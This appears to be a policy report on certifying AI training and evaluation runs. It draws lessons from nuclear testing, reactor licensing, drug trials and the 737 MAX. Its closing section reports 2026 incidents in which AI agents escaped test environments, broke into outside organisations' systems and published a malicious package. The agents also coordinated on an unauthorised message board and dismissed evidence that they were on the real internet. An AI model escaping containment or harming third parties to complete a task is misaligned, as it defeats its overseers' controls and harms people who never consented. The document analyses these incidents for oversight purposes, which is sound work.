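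The results were good. Of more than 200 tests between Baneberry and the late 1980s, four, or about 2 per cent, had containment failures that the panel did not predict. Those tests released about 54,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) in total, including deliberate releases, whereas Baneberry alone had released 6.7 million. But nobody knows how many of the tests the panel doubted would have failed, because none of them took place as planned. Riola, one of the four failures, had moved to a new site after the panel rejected the first one. It received eight A ratings there, but leaked after exploding with only a small fraction of its expected yield.

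Another of the four, Diagonal Line, was less of a surprise. The panel had thought a slow leak very likely, because the rock would release carbon dioxide, but did not expect anyone to detect it off the site. Officials went ahead because they judged the test worth the risk, and detectors outside the site then picked up the leak. Keeping the panel away from questions of cost and purpose had protected its advice, but others still weighed those questions after the panel had given it.

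A test could also meet the definition of success despite heavy damage and a large release of radioactive material. In the 1986 Mighty Oak test, radioactive material broke through two of the tunnel's three barriers and the explosion destroyed $32 million of equipment. The operators then deliberately released 36,000 curies to clear the tunnel, more than three times the total from all four official failures. Because the release was intentional and controlled, the panel did not count Mighty Oak as a containment failure.

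It also did not count Midas Myth, which all nine members had rated A in 1984. No radioactive material escaped, but three hours after the explosion the ground above the tunnel collapsed, injuring several people, one of whom later died. Investigators concluded that the engineers should have foreseen the collapse, since similar explosions elsewhere on the site had sometimes left craters. Nobody had analyzed the possibility because no tunnel test had ever produced a crater.

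### Changing a reactor without asking

A nuclear reactor runs for decades, and its operator regularly replaces parts, revises procedures and runs experiments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, could not review all of this in advance, so its rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets the operator do some of it without asking for approval.

The rule depends on a document called the final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and analyses the accidents it might suffer. The operator compares each proposed change or test with that report. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the current text in the government's online edition of federal regulations, it must obtain an amendment to its licence first if the change would:

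- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident already analysed
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of calculation used in the safety analysis.

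These are eight criteria, because each of the first three items combines two. The operator also needs an amendment for any change to the technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the licence.

If no amendment is necessary, the operator writes down why and goes ahead. It must send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years. The operator must keep the full written evaluation for at least five years, and NRC inspectors can examine it.

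An older version of the rule lacked the word "minimal", so an operator needed approval if the probability of an accident might increase at all, and a trivial change could mean a long wait. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1999 to clarify it and, according to the NRC's inspection guidance, *Changes, Tests and Experiments*, to give operators limited extra flexibility. A newer set of reactor rules, in eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, also permits some changes without prior approval.

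Without the last item in the list, an operator whose plan failed the original calculation could switch to a more favourable one and pass. The item allows an operator to change the method only if the results are essentially the same or more cautious, or if the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. An AI developer could be tempted to switch methods too. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, and the hardware formula put a run at 1.05×10^26 FLOP while the architecture formula put it at 9.8×10^25, the developer would have a strong reason to choose the architecture formula.

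The rule's main weakness is that the operator judges its own changes. In 2010 and 2011 the owner of the San Onofre plant in California installed redesigned steam generators. It obtained NRC approval for some related licence changes but relied on 50.59 for most of the redesign. In January 2012 a tube in one generator leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of other tubes. The designers' computer model had underestimated how fast the steam would flow. The plant never restarted, and in 2014 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had missed opportunities to examine whether the replacement needed a licence amendment.

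A two-year reporting interval would also be far too long for AI. The example run takes 42 days, so a developer could complete 17 like it before a report was due.

### Starting and changing a drug trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application describes the drug, the planned trial and the doctors who will run it. Under Title 21, Part 312 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. The FDA can also let it start sooner.

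The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. It can impose one if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running it are unqualified, if the written information given to those doctors is misleading, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. In later phases, it can also block a trial whose design clearly cannot achieve its stated purpose. Anything else the FDA tells the company about the application is only advice.

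The 30-day wait therefore lets the FDA block a trial without making the company wait indefinitely for an answer. It also means that a trial can start because nobody at the FDA noticed a problem. When the FDA doesn't object, it isn't certifying that the drug is safe. It could hardly do so before the trial, because one purpose of the trial is to find out whether the drug is safe.

*Protocol Amendments*, guidance from the University of California, San Francisco, gives examples of changes that require an amendment to a clinical trial's protocol, its written plan. They include raising the dose or lengthening treatment, significantly increasing the number of participants, adding or removing a control group, and dropping a safety test. Before making such a change, the company must submit it to the FDA and get approval from an ethics board, in either order, according to a 2001 edition of the Code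 of Federal Regulations.

A company that amends a trial does not have to wait another 30 days. It can proceed once the ethics board has approved the amendment and the FDA has received it. In defending its power to impose holds with immediate effect, the FDA argued that it had little time to decide whether a trial should begin, and that a company could then significantly alter the trial without giving it advance notice. An AI rule with the same gap would let a developer get approval for a small run and enlarge it the next day, as long as some other reviewer agreed.

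The exception for emergencies is sensible. Doctors can make a change at once and inform the FDA and the ethics board afterwards, but only if it would remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants, so they couldn't use the exception to raise a dose for convenience. Small one-off departures from the protocol also need review. HHS, the federal health department, quotes an FDA manual that requires a doctor to get approval from both the ethics board and the company before admitting a single ineligible patient, unless there is an immediate hazard.

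Companies must also report side effects while a trial is running. They have 15 days to report one that is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug, and seven days if it is fatal or life-threatening. These deadlines apply even if the trial is going to plan.

Approving a trial's rules does not ensure that researchers follow them. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, died four days after his treatment. According to the FDA, the researchers had treated him even though a blood test put him outside the protocol's limits, and had failed to report earlier side effects that should have halted the trial. The approved plan contained the right protections, but the FDA learned only after his death that the researchers had not followed it.

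### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX in the 2010s as an update of an older jet. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward on the wings and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counteract this, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots would almost never attempt. It needed two signals to activate: a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a high g-force. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing assessed the effects of a software malfunction and concluded that pilots could cope.

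Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover low-speed flight. The software no longer needed the g-force signal, so one faulty angle sensor could activate it. It could now move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before, and could do so again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it.

Boeing did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a safety assessment that reflected the stronger version of MCAS. An FAA spokesman later told the *New York Times* that the change had not triggered a new assessment because it did not affect what the agency considered the most critical phase of flight, at higher speeds. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty angle readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes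 crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In June 2020 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA's flight-test staff had known Boeing had expanded MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed had not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities, had similarly found in October 2019 that Boeing gave information about MCAS in fragments to separate groups, making it hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do.

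Boeing also withheld information. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS. The agency had earlier agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee blamed both Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA.

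Much of the dispute concerned delegation. The FAA lets certain Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf because it has too few engineers to do it all itself. The House staff described cases in which these employees knew of safety problems but did not tell the agency. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary had defended delegation in January 2020, arguing that it was necessary and had served aviation well for years. That is fair in general, but a delegate's loyalty to the FAA does little good if the FAA never gets the information.

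Boeing's assessment also assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and respond within about four seconds. According to the House staff, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and considered the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board said in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement of the tail without the many alarms that the faulty sensor would also have caused.

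Criteria like those in the reactor rule would almost certainly have required approval before MCAS was expanded, because a malfunction of the expanded system could have far worse consequences than the malfunction Boeing had analysed. The FAA's staff should also have received a single document comparing the old design with the new one. Some of them knew about the 2.5 degrees, but the engineers who were still relying on 0.6 did not.

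### Lessons for AI runs

The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Claim before the test or change | Who decided | If the plan or design changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear yield | Yield will not exceed 150 kilotons | The testing country, with 200 days' notice of larger tests | Consultations over a slight, unintended breach |
| Nuclear containment | No radioactivity detectable off the site | Energy officials, advised by the panel | Final briefings compared the plan with the work, and delays meant repeating meetings |
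| Reactor changes | The change meets none of the eight criteria | The operator | Licence amendment first if it meets any of them |
| Drug trials | The risk to participants is reasonable | The FDA, within 30 days | Notice to the FDA and approval from an ethics board, except for immediate hazards |
| 737 MAX | Pilots can cope if MCAS malfunctions | The FAA and Boeing employees acting for it | Boeing sent no revised assessment of the stronger MCAS |

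Compute is the part of a run certificate most like nuclear yield, but it is easier to keep under a limit. The developer in the example can stop its run at 9.5×10^25 FLOP, while nobody can stop an explosion at 150 kilotons. Legislators therefore have little reason to tolerate slight breaches of a compute cap.

A version of the Soviet-American understanding might suit a ban on touching outside systems better, because a model can get past a barrier that its developer built and tested in good faith. A developer would also have less reason to hide a first minor breach if it expected consultations instead of an automatic fine. But the law would have to define "minor", whereas the two governments never defined "slight".

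The nuclear engineers' habit of planning for the highest credible yield applies directly to AI runs. In the example, the developer expects to use 7.2×10^25 FLOP, but the booked chips could deliver up to 1.08×10^26. A reviewer should start from the higher figure and ask what will keep the run from reaching it.

Engineers predict nuclear yields and the loads on an aircraft's wing using physics they have tested many times, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of what abilities a training run will produce. This contrast can be overstated, because underground nuclear testing also began with very little theory. For more than a decade, nobody could properly explain why the rock usually contained the explosions, and early explanations amounted to little more than a "mystical magical membrane". Engineers relied instead on a rule of thumb, a growing safety margin and experience from a long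 series of similar explosions.

AI developers have no such series of tests. A company that started four very large runs a year would need 50 years to match the panel's 200 tests, and by then its early runs would provide little evidence about its current ones. The engineers at the Nevada site could also recognise a failure with a radiation detector, whereas an AI developer can fail to notice that a model has acquired a dangerous ability and then wrongly count the run as evidence that its forecasts are reliable.

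Boeing, too, could calculate how 2.5 degrees of tail movement would affect the 737 MAX, but it misjudged what startled pilots would do next. In an AI certificate, a developer could likewise estimate compute precisely but misjudge how the model will behave. A regulator should therefore be wary of trusting the behaviour forecast more because the compute estimate is accurate.

Drug trials are the better model for abilities that nobody can calculate in advance. A company cannot work out from chemistry alone what a new drug will do to people, so it usually starts with small doses and few participants, and the FDA can suspend the trial if something goes wrong. An AI developer can proceed in a similar way by testing checkpoints during training. But any harm from a drug falls mostly on the person who takes it, and suspending the trial protects later participants. If a thief copies a checkpoint, or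 a model gets into other companies' computers, stopping the run may come too late to protect people who never agreed to take part.

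## When should a run be certified, and what happens when the plan changes?

A developer should sign a run certificate after settling the run's configuration and before starting the run. Any later change that weakens the evidence behind the certificate should require a new one. No law yet requires this, but existing rules for medical devices and modified AI models deal with parts of the same problem.

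### Signing early or late

A regulator could require a signature when the developer commits money and chips to a run, settles the final configuration, or launches the run. It could also require signatures at set checkpoints, or when the developer moves from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

Certifying a run early lets a reviewer stop a bad one before the developer has spent much on it, but the plan will change before launch. Six months ahead, the developer in the example might know only that it wants between 3×10^11 and 5×10^11 parameters and between 2×10^13 and 4×10^13 tokens. The run could take from 3.6×10^25 to 1.2×10^26 FLOP, so nobody could say whether it would stay under the cap of 10^26.

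A certificate issued late in a run is accurate, but by then the developer has spent money it can't recover. By day 30 of the planned 42, the developer can estimate the total almost exactly, but it has already spent $72 million, at $2 an hour for each of its 50,000 chips.

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, looked for the point at which a developer knows that a model will cross the EU's compute threshold. They identified six "knowledge points":

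| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of waiting until then, or of acting so soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough design and the most compute it could use | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
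| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips | Little time for regulators to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Late for prevention |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | Final compute | Too late for prevention |

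They recommend that developers notify the Commission at the fourth point, when they have committed their resources but used little of the compute. By then a developer can supply the cluster's specifications, its expected utilisation, the dataset's size, and the run's shortest and longest likely durations. A certificate needs the same information, so this is also the best time for the main signature.

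It is less clear how much warning this would give. The study's table puts resource commitment no more than two weeks before training, but according to its summary, developers typically finalise their compute allocation three to four weeks before. Erben and colleagues relied on limited public information and informal conversations with company employees, and expect the timing to vary considerably between companies.

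A few days is long enough to check a compute estimate but not to examine a network for ways out of it. The developer could give reviewers a draft during the scaling experiments and sign the final version once the configuration is settled. Reviewers would then have two to six weeks, and at the end would only need to examine the changes since the draft.

Launch is a poor time for a first signature because the chips are already sitting idle, at a cost of $2.4 million a day. A short check is still useful then to confirm that engineers have set up the run described in the certificate, much like the final briefing before an American nuclear test.

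The move to reinforcement learning should have its own signature, because the model may start using tools and acting on computer systems, and the developer knows far more about the model than it did at launch. This stage may also begin soon after the developer decides on it. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer adding large-scale training to an existing model doesn't have to design a new architecture and may need fewer scaling experiments.

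They also expect that some developers may stop doing separate runs and update their models continuously, which would leave no single moment of commitment. They suggest requiring notice when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. A certificate could likewise cover a period and a compute budget. A developer adding 2×10^24 FLOP a week would reach 10^26 FLOP after 50 weeks, and would have to renew a three-month certificate three times before then.

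### Catching a 40 per cent extension

Suppose the developer certifies the example run at 7.2×10^25 FLOP, with no reinforcement learning to follow. On day 30 the model is still improving quickly, so the engineers decide to train it on 4.2×10^13 tokens instead of 3×10^13. This is 40 per cent more data, and the total becomes

6 × (4×10^11) × (4.2×10^13) = 1.008×10^26 FLOP.

The new plan exceeds the cap by less than 1 per cent. If the chips keep working at the planned speed, the extension unfolds as follows:

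- **Day 30:** The engineers change the number of tokens. The run has used about 5.2×10^25 FLOP.
- **Day 42:** The run reaches the end of the certified plan, and the original booking for the chips runs out.
- **Day 55:** The run reaches 9.5×10^25 FLOP, where the developer has programmed it to stop automatically.
- **Day 58:** If someone has disabled the automatic stop, the run crosses the cap about 11 hours before it finishes.

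The change rule should catch this on day 30. The engineers have to edit a number in the run's settings, and the software that manages those settings can calculate the new total and block the edit until someone approves it. If that fails, the finance department has a second chance to catch the change, because the extra 17 days of chips cost about $40 million.

Relying on the automatic stop would be a mistake. By day 55 the developer would have spent about $32 million on an extension it could not legally finish. Training software also usually makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters as the planned end approaches, so a run that stops three days early tends to produce a worse model than one planned to end there from the start. The engineers would have a strong motive to get the stop raised.

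A reviewer might have prevented this before launch by asking what the developer would do if the model was still improving on day 42. The developer could then have planned for up to 3.45×10^13 tokens, or about 8.3×10^25 FLOP, which would still have left the 20 per cent margin suggested for this run.

### Four ways to allow for change

The strictest certificate covers a **fixed plan**, such as exactly 4×10^11 parameters, 3×10^13 tokens, 50,000 named chips and 42 days, and any departure from the plan ends it. This would be easy for reviewers to apply, but no large run could comply. Erben and colleagues report that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes. At that rate, the example cluster would have a failure roughly every hour, and each replacement chip would void the certificate.

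A certificate can instead set an **envelope** of permitted values. The example certificate might allow up to 3.45×10^13 tokens, 55,000 chips and 50 days. The signer must also limit total compute, because values that are each acceptable alone can together exceed the cap. For example, 55,000 chips running for 50 days at 60 per cent of peak speed would perform about 1.4×10^26 FLOP. A ceiling of 8.3×10^25 FLOP on planned compute would rule out the 40 per cent extension while still allowing for ordinary variation.

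With **staged certificates**, the developer certifies one part of the run at a time. It might certify pre-training first, then use the results to certify reinforcement learning. This suits limits on the model's abilities, which the developer can measure better as training proceeds. Erben and colleagues mention a test that could be used between stages. The developer predicts how the model will score on later evaluations, and the regulator can impose more requirements if the predictions are poor.

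A developer that certifies each stage separately could leave the hardest one to certify until last. Suppose it certifies pre-training at 7.2×10^25 FLOP and then asks to add reinforcement learning that takes another 2.88×10^25. The reviewer would have to refuse because the total would exceed the limit, but by then the developer would have spent $100 million on a model it regards as unfinished. The first certificate should therefore include a compute budget for every later stage, even if the developer certifies the details afterwards.

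The fourth option is to get **changes approved in advance**. American law already allows this for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs FDA permission to sell a device of significant risk, and may need it again for a major change. Repeated approval is awkward for devices that use AI, because manufacturers often want to retrain the software on new data. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024), Congress gave the agency express authority in December 2022 to approve "predetermined change control plans". A manufacturer that makes a change consistent with its approved plan does not have to submit a new application.

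The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the agency's advice on such plans for AI software. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the recommended contents: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, a plan for software that looks for tumours in scans might let the manufacturer retrain the software on images from a new scanner, as long as it still finds at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a fixed test set.

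An AI developer could similarly get approval to replace failed chips, return to an earlier checkpoint after an error, or swap up to 5 per cent of the data for text that has passed the same filter. Each item would need a limit and a test, because approval to "improve the data as necessary" would allow any change to the data.

The comparison with medical devices is limited. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may approve a plan for changing a device only if the device remains safe and effective without any of the changes. The manufacturer therefore starts with a working product that the agency has already examined, and can test each new version before patients use it. A model in training has no approved version to fall back on, and nobody can fully test the effects of another 10^13 tokens before training on them. Advance approval of changes to a run is therefore best kept for routine engineering.

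The four designs can also be combined. For a run like the example, the most practical certificate would set an envelope for compute, list a few approved repairs and substitutions, and require a second signature before reinforcement learning. A fixed plan makes sense only for the barrier between the model and outside systems, where even a small change can create a way out.

### Record, notify or recertify

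Engineers need a quick way to tell which changes matter. A simple rule would have three levels:

- **Record.** The change stays within the envelope or appears on the approved list. The developer logs it and carries on.
- **Notify.** The change departs from the plan, but the evidence still supports every claim in the certificate. The developer tells the reviewer before making it.
- **Recertify.** The change could break a limit, or the old evidence no longer supports the certificate. The developer must wait until the officer has signed a new one.

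Recertification is for material changes. It resembles the American reactor rule, under which some changes require a licence amendment first.

Suppose computer code makes up 10 per cent of the training data, and the developer wants to raise it to 20 per cent by removing other text. The number of tokens stays the same, so the compute does too. But the developer forecast the model's abilities by training small models on the old mix, and more code might make the model better at hacking. If the law limits only compute, the developer only has to give notice of the change. If the law also limits hacking skill, the developer needs a new forecast and a new certificate. If the developer were only replacing 1 per cent of the text with similar text, it could simply record the change.

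**A longer run.** A run can take longer because it does more computation or because the chips run more slowly. If the chips achieve 28 per cent of their peak speed instead of 40, the same training takes 60 days and still uses 7.2×10^25 FLOP. The developer should notify the reviewer, who may want to know why, but the compute claim remains true. Training on 10 per cent more tokens raises the total to 7.9×10^25 FLOP, which is inside the envelope and needs only a record. The 40 per cent extension requires a new certificate, which the officer could not honestly sign.

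Adding a tool or network permission should require recertification, even if it takes one line of configuration and adds almost no compute. For example, engineers might want the model to download software packages from a public server during reinforcement learning. They tested the barrier before it had this opening, so their 300 failed escape attempts are little evidence that the changed network is secure. If they remove a permission, they need only record the change.

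Suppose the developer forecast that the finished model would score 20 per cent on a hacking test, and a checkpoint halfway through the run scores 35 per cent. The developer should pause and recertify because the forecast was badly wrong, even though nobody has changed the plan and the score is still below the 40 per cent at which the developer promised to stop. A rule that required recertification only after deliberate changes would miss this case. The developer should at least report a score far below the forecast, because the test may be faulty.

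Someone other than the engineer who wants the change should choose the level, and should choose the higher one when in doubt. The rule also needs an emergency exception like the one for drug trials, so that engineers can disconnect a network immediately and do the paperwork afterwards.

Sometimes the limit changes instead of the plan. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year, and want regulators to publish guidance in advance so that developers are not surprised mid-run. Except in an emergency, a legislature that lowers a hard cap should probably let certified runs finish under the old one, because otherwise a developer could not rely on a certificate for even 42 days.

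### Small changes, split runs and later fine-tuning

A developer could try to avoid recertification by making many small changes. If notification were enough for any increase of up to 4 per cent, the developer could add 4 per cent nine times and bring the example run to about 1.02×10^26 FLOP. The remedy is to compare each revised plan with the plan in the original certificate, not with the latest version.

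American medical device law has a similar safeguard. Some manufacturers get permission to sell a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. The U.S. Code requires them to compare it with the version of the older device that the FDA authorised before any changes were made under a predetermined plan, not with a changed version. A manufacturer therefore can't use a series of planned changes to move the standard that later devices have to meet.

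A bolder way around the cap is to split the run. The developer could certify a run of 6×10^25 FLOP, save the final checkpoint, and start a "new" run of 4.8×10^25 FLOP from it. Each run is well below the cap, but the resulting model has taken 1.08×10^26 FLOP to train. The European Commission avoids this problem for its own threshold by treating all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life, which begins with the large pre-training run. A certificate should likewise identify the run's starting checkpoint and include the compute already used to produce it.

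The developer might then bring in another company to do the second half. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper and colleagues propose defining "developer" to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so both companies' compute would count together. They also foresee a developer publishing a half-trained model and then treating it as a free public resource. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators count anything the developer itself released openly within, for example, the previous six months.

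Both definitions have loopholes. Two companies could cooperate without a contract, or a developer could wait seven months. Under a hard cap, it would be safer to count all the compute used to train the weights, no matter who used it. This could put a developer over the cap for innocently building on someone else's open model, but the developer can check the model's history before starting. If no one has published that history, the developer will have to estimate it and leave a larger margin.

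Developers can also hide a split by training a teacher model as a separate project. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which had reported direct development costs of under $6 million. They say its developer improved it by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and the reported figure excluded the cost of training R1.

Later fine-tuning raises the same problem more slowly. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that avoids a legal threshold by fine-tuning an existing model on general data instead of training a larger one from scratch. The Biden order did not make clear whether the fine-tuning would count toward the threshold.

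Under the vetoed text of SB 1047, a fine-tuned copy of a model the bill already covered would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it would have remained a "derivative" of the original. This test would have helped to decide who is responsible for a very large model, but it would not have stopped a developer from adding 2.88×10^25 FLOP to a model that began at 7.2×10^25.

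A reviewer who checks only total compute can also miss a switch to a more efficient method. In model expansion, engineers enlarge a trained small model instead of training a large one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. If the developer in the example switched to expansion after certification, the run might stay at 7.2×10^25 FLOP and produce a model that would otherwise have taken between 9×10^25 and 3×10^26 FLOP. The developer would still comply with the cap, but it should have to notify the reviewer, and recertify if the certificate included a forecast of the model's abilities.

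### The EU's one-third rule

The EU already has a numerical test for large modifications, but for a different purpose, which is to help decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result, with a provider's legal duties. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission said that this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

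A third of the example model's 7.2×10^25 training FLOP is 2.4×10^25. If another company bought the finished model and carried out the 40 per cent extension, it would use 2.88×10^25 FLOP and become the provider. If it used 2×10^25 instead, it normally would not. Because the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider would also take on the extra duties for such models, starting with notifying the Commission. Its documentation and copyright duties would cover only the modification.

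The threshold is relative because the same change takes more compute in a larger model. Training on another 10^12 tokens takes about 2.4×10^24 FLOP for a model with 4×10^11 parameters, but only 6×10^22 FLOP for one with 10^10 parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the same change differently depending on model size.

If the second company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models.

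The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high, so that most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. The Commission judges each case individually. The rule applies only to companies other than the original developer, so the developer cannot use it to add a third more compute without telling anyone.

The one-third rule would be a bad test for a material change under a hard cap. A developer that certified a run at 8×10^25 FLOP could add 30 per cent, reach 1.04×10^26 and break the cap without needing a new certificate. Successive companies could also break it. If one added 30 per cent to the example model and the next added 30 per cent to the result, the total would be about 1.2×10^26, though neither addition would reach the one-third threshold. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses a much stricter trigger of a tenth of the original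 compute.

The AI Act's separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment, depend on the effect of a change instead of the compute behind it. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a company whose modification results in a high-risk system may become that system's new provider. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that systems already in service when the high-risk rules take effect come under them only if their design later changes significantly. A run certificate needs both a compute test and a test based on effect. The effect test would catch a new network permission, which a compute test could not, but companies can argue for a long time about which changes are significant.

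### Stopping the run

A certificate can lapse because it expires, the developer makes a material change without recertifying, or someone finds that a statement in it was false. The safest rule is that the run may continue only while a valid certificate covers it, so that a lapse stops the run without anyone having to make the case for stopping.

A run should be easier to stop than to restart. The software should automatically stop the run at the compute limit, and any engineer on duty should be able to pause it without asking a manager. The officer who signed the certificate should have a duty to stop the run on learning that the certificate no longer holds, and a regulator should be able to order a stop if the officer doesn't act. To restart, the developer would need a new certificate.

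Pausing is cheap enough to make this reasonable, because the engineers can resume from a checkpoint. In the example, idle chips cost $100,000 an hour, so a six-hour false alarm costs $600,000, or 0.6 per cent of the run's planned cost. The developer can also use the chips for other permitted work.

The reason for the lapse should determine how quickly the run has to stop. If a compliant run outlasts its certificate because the hardware was slow, the regulator could allow a few days for renewal. If the engineers have opened an uncertified route to the internet, they should close it at once and stop the run while they find out what the model did with it.

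### What happens to the checkpoints

If the developer could simply release the latest checkpoint from a stopped run, it would lose little by letting its certificate lapse.

In the example, the checkpoint from the end of day 42 is within the certified plan, and the developer should be free to use it. Suppose the engineers continue without a new certificate until day 50. Training to that point has used about 8.6×10^25 FLOP, which is below the cap but outside the certificate. The developer should have to lock away the day 50 checkpoint, with no further training, internal use or release, until a reviewer has examined the extension. If the reviewer finds no other problem, the developer could certify the checkpoint late and pay a penalty for not waiting. Without the penalty, developers would routinely extend runs before seeking a new certificate.

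No certificate could have covered a checkpoint above 10^26 FLOP, so the developer should go back to the last lawful checkpoint and eventually delete the later ones. It should keep them at first, because an outside verifier may need them to work out what happened. In the meantime, the developer could encrypt them and give the verifier one of the two keys needed to open them. The deletion order would also have to cover copies, models distilled from the checkpoints and any training data they had generated.

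Returning to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help much if the run stopped because of a dangerous ability. A checkpoint from the previous day is probably almost as dangerous as the one that failed the test, and a thief could train it further. The developer should tighten security around all recent checkpoints and let only the people investigating the result use them. It should also test older ones to find out when the ability appeared.

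## What should be certified before an evaluation run?

The checkpoint tests that a developer promises in a run certificate are also evaluation runs, and some can break the law. In 2026, models under test broke into outside organisations' computers several times. Developers should therefore certify any evaluation in which a model can act on a network, and compare the live system with the certificate immediately before starting.

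### How a test can break a limit

Developers train a released model to refuse harmful requests, and usually add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs. Testing how well the model can hack requires removing some of this protection, because a refusal reveals little about ability. OpenAI explains in the technical report on its July incident that it runs such tests without its production classifiers to estimate the most a model can do.

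Testers also give the model tools and a network of machines to attack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. If that network has a route to the internet, the model can use the same skills to attack a real company's machines.

The main limit is computer-misuse law. The American hacking statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both forbid accessing computers without authorisation. A test is lawful because the target's owner has agreed to it, and neither a developer nor its contractor can consent for a third party. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the outside organisations in several of the 2026 cases had not consented, and that the incidents could also raise questions under data-protection law.

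Even if prosecutors could not prove intent, a developer would find it harder after 2026 to claim that it could not have foreseen such a break-in.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) escaped an isolated OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release. The agents were looking for solutions to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board were among those 198.

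OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

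OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 attempts at test tasks and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. All six took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and neither company knew the machines were connected. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it.

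Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. But after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. Anthropic still believes that a properly closed network would have prevented all four incidents. A tester can't count on the model to notice that a barrier is missing and stop.

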